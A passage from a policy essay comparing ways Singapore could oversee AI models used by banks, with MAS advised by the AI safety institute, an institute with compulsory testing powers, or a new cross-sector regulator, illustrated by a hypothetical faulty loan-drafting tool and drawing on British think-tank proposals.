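But the new test would not have found the sentence before Bank A did, and the next fault may have a trigger that nobody has thought of. Testing also does not make anyone act on a bad result. Much of Singapore's assurance work is voluntary, as Lim acknowledges. When a member of parliament asked in 2024 whether the national AI strategy required providers to assess risks before release, MCI (2024) pointed to a framework that recommends good practices. MAS can make a test mandatory in finance, but the vendor's law-firm clients would have to know about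 the test and ask for it themselves.

Lim adds that Singapore's tests will be worth little if other countries don't accept them. Acceptance abroad matters more for getting developers to cooperate than for protecting a bank in Singapore. Developers have a better reason to cooperate if the results count in several markets, whereas the bank needs to know whether its own tool works.

### MAS decides and the institute advises

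The simplest design leaves all powers over financial firms with MAS and makes the institute its formal adviser. The institute would repeat Bank A's test and look for other triggers, and MAS would decide what the banks had to do. This would draw on the institute's understanding of language models and MAS's understanding of what happens to a bank that has lost the guarantees on its loans.

The Tony Blair Institute recommended a similar division of work in Britain. It wanted the AI institute to be an independent technical body, established by law, that shared information and testing tools with each sector's regulators. It argued that making the AI institute a regulator would undermine the trust its work with companies depended on. It also thought the AI institute should concentrate on methods and standards instead of doing every test itself. That seems sensible for Singapore, where one university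 centre could not test every bank's application.

The design would work quickly because banks would answer to only one authority. But the institute's researchers would need legal permission to examine Bank A's real drafts, and they would have to be bound by the same duty of secrecy as MAS's own staff.

The main weakness is independence, because MAS promotes Singapore as a financial centre as well as supervising its banks. In *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, Gan (2026) announced three national AI missions for financial services, on preventing financial crime, lending to small businesses and making transactions by AI agents safe. Gan chairs MAS and is also deputy prime minister and a trade minister. A supervisor that has promised to spread AI may hesitate to suspend a popular model, although a scandal over faulty loans would also harm those missions.

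Several of Singapore's financial Acts let firms appeal to a minister against certain MAS decisions. If MAS excluded a model, a bank might have to ask one cabinet member to overrule an authority that another chairs. A small tribunal with some technical members would be better for these appeals. The institute could publish its findings, without customers' details or the triggering sentence, so that outsiders could judge whether MAS had taken its advice.

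An adviser's independence needs legal protection too. The Tony Blair Institute argues that Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was less effective because the government never carried out its plan to make the centre independent. Singapore's institute depends on government grants, so a published mandate with several years of funding would make it easier for the institute to disagree with MAS.

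### An institute with power to test

In the second design, the institute could demand models and records directly, without going through MAS or IMDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued for such powers in Britain. It reported that three of the four major developers had not given Britain's AI safety institute the early access it had requested. It proposed that the safety institute and other regulators be able to compel access to models, training data and documentation, and block the release of unsafe products.

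The evidence about access is out of date, since by October 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models by agreement. The argument about enforcement still holds, because if a company can ignore a bad result, the test protects only the customers who read that result and choose another product.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that Britain could make access a condition of operating in its market of almost 70 million people. Singapore has about 6 million people, so a developer would lose less by leaving. An institute that threatened Anthropic or Microsoft with legal demands might also lose some of the voluntary cooperation it recently gained, to gain a right it could not enforce in California. A frontier developer might cooperate anyway if it valued Singapore's tests or feared losing Singapore's banks as customers, but the risk is greater for Singapore than for Britain.

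A narrower power would avoid most of this. Parliament could let the institute obtain models and test records already in Singapore from the firms that use or sell them there. In the hypothetical case, the institute could then examine the vendor's derivative without compelling anyone abroad. Because the institute is part of a university, Parliament might prefer to give the power to IMDA and have the institute's researchers do the testing under IMDA's authority.

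A safety institute can have a legal mandate without the power to compel companies. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes a British plan to establish the country's institute in law to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. Such a mandate could protect an institute's independence without frightening companies, but the institute still could not make an unwilling vendor hand over a model.

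The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security tests of AI models, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Singapore's institute is a university centre and may not have that knowledge. The Cyber Security Agency or another security agency would therefore probably have to lead such tests, even if the institute had the legal power to obtain the model.

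### A new AI regulator

A cross-sector regulator could order the vendor to correct its software for every customer, including the law firms. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI proposes turning the AI institute into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards for frontier models. An independent regulator would have less reason than MAS to protect the financial industry's plans for AI. But ControlAI's proposal is about the most capable models, and a model that drafts loan agreements badly may be far less capable than those.

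Funding and staffing an AI regulator would be serious problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that specialist skills and computing could make an AI regulator more expensive. It suggests that fees or levies on industry may be necessary. Singapore's regulator could be smaller, but it would have to compete with MAS, CSA, IMDA and the banks for the same specialists.

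The new regulator could also disagree with MAS. If it decided that Qwen was safe for general business use, but MAS thought Qwen too unreliable for loan agreements, Bank A would need to know whose decision applied to its tool. The law could make MAS responsible for financial firms and the new regulator responsible for suppliers and for sectors that have no regulator. But a vendor that sells to both banks and law firms would still have to satisfy both authorities.

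The Tony Blair Institute thought Britain might eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but reported disagreement over whether to create one soon or wait for better safety standards. Ministers could hold interim powers. The Institute also called for more money for existing regulators. The government had given them £10 million to build AI skills, compared with £400 million for Britain's AI safety institute until the end of the decade. Singapore should avoid a similar imbalance, because a report on Qwen from its own safety institute will do little for the law firms' clients if nobody at the legal profession's regulator can understand it.

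A short Act could fill the most obvious gap for much less money. It could let an existing agency, such as IMDA or CSA, require suppliers to disclose their base models and warn business customers of serious defects. In the hypothetical case, the vendor would have to warn the law firms as well as Bank C once it knew of the defect, and the agency could penalise it for failing to do so. Singapore would have a much stronger reason to pay for a new regulator if the agency's records later showed that firms in several sectors were ignoring warnings about dangerous models and that no existing regulator could stop them.
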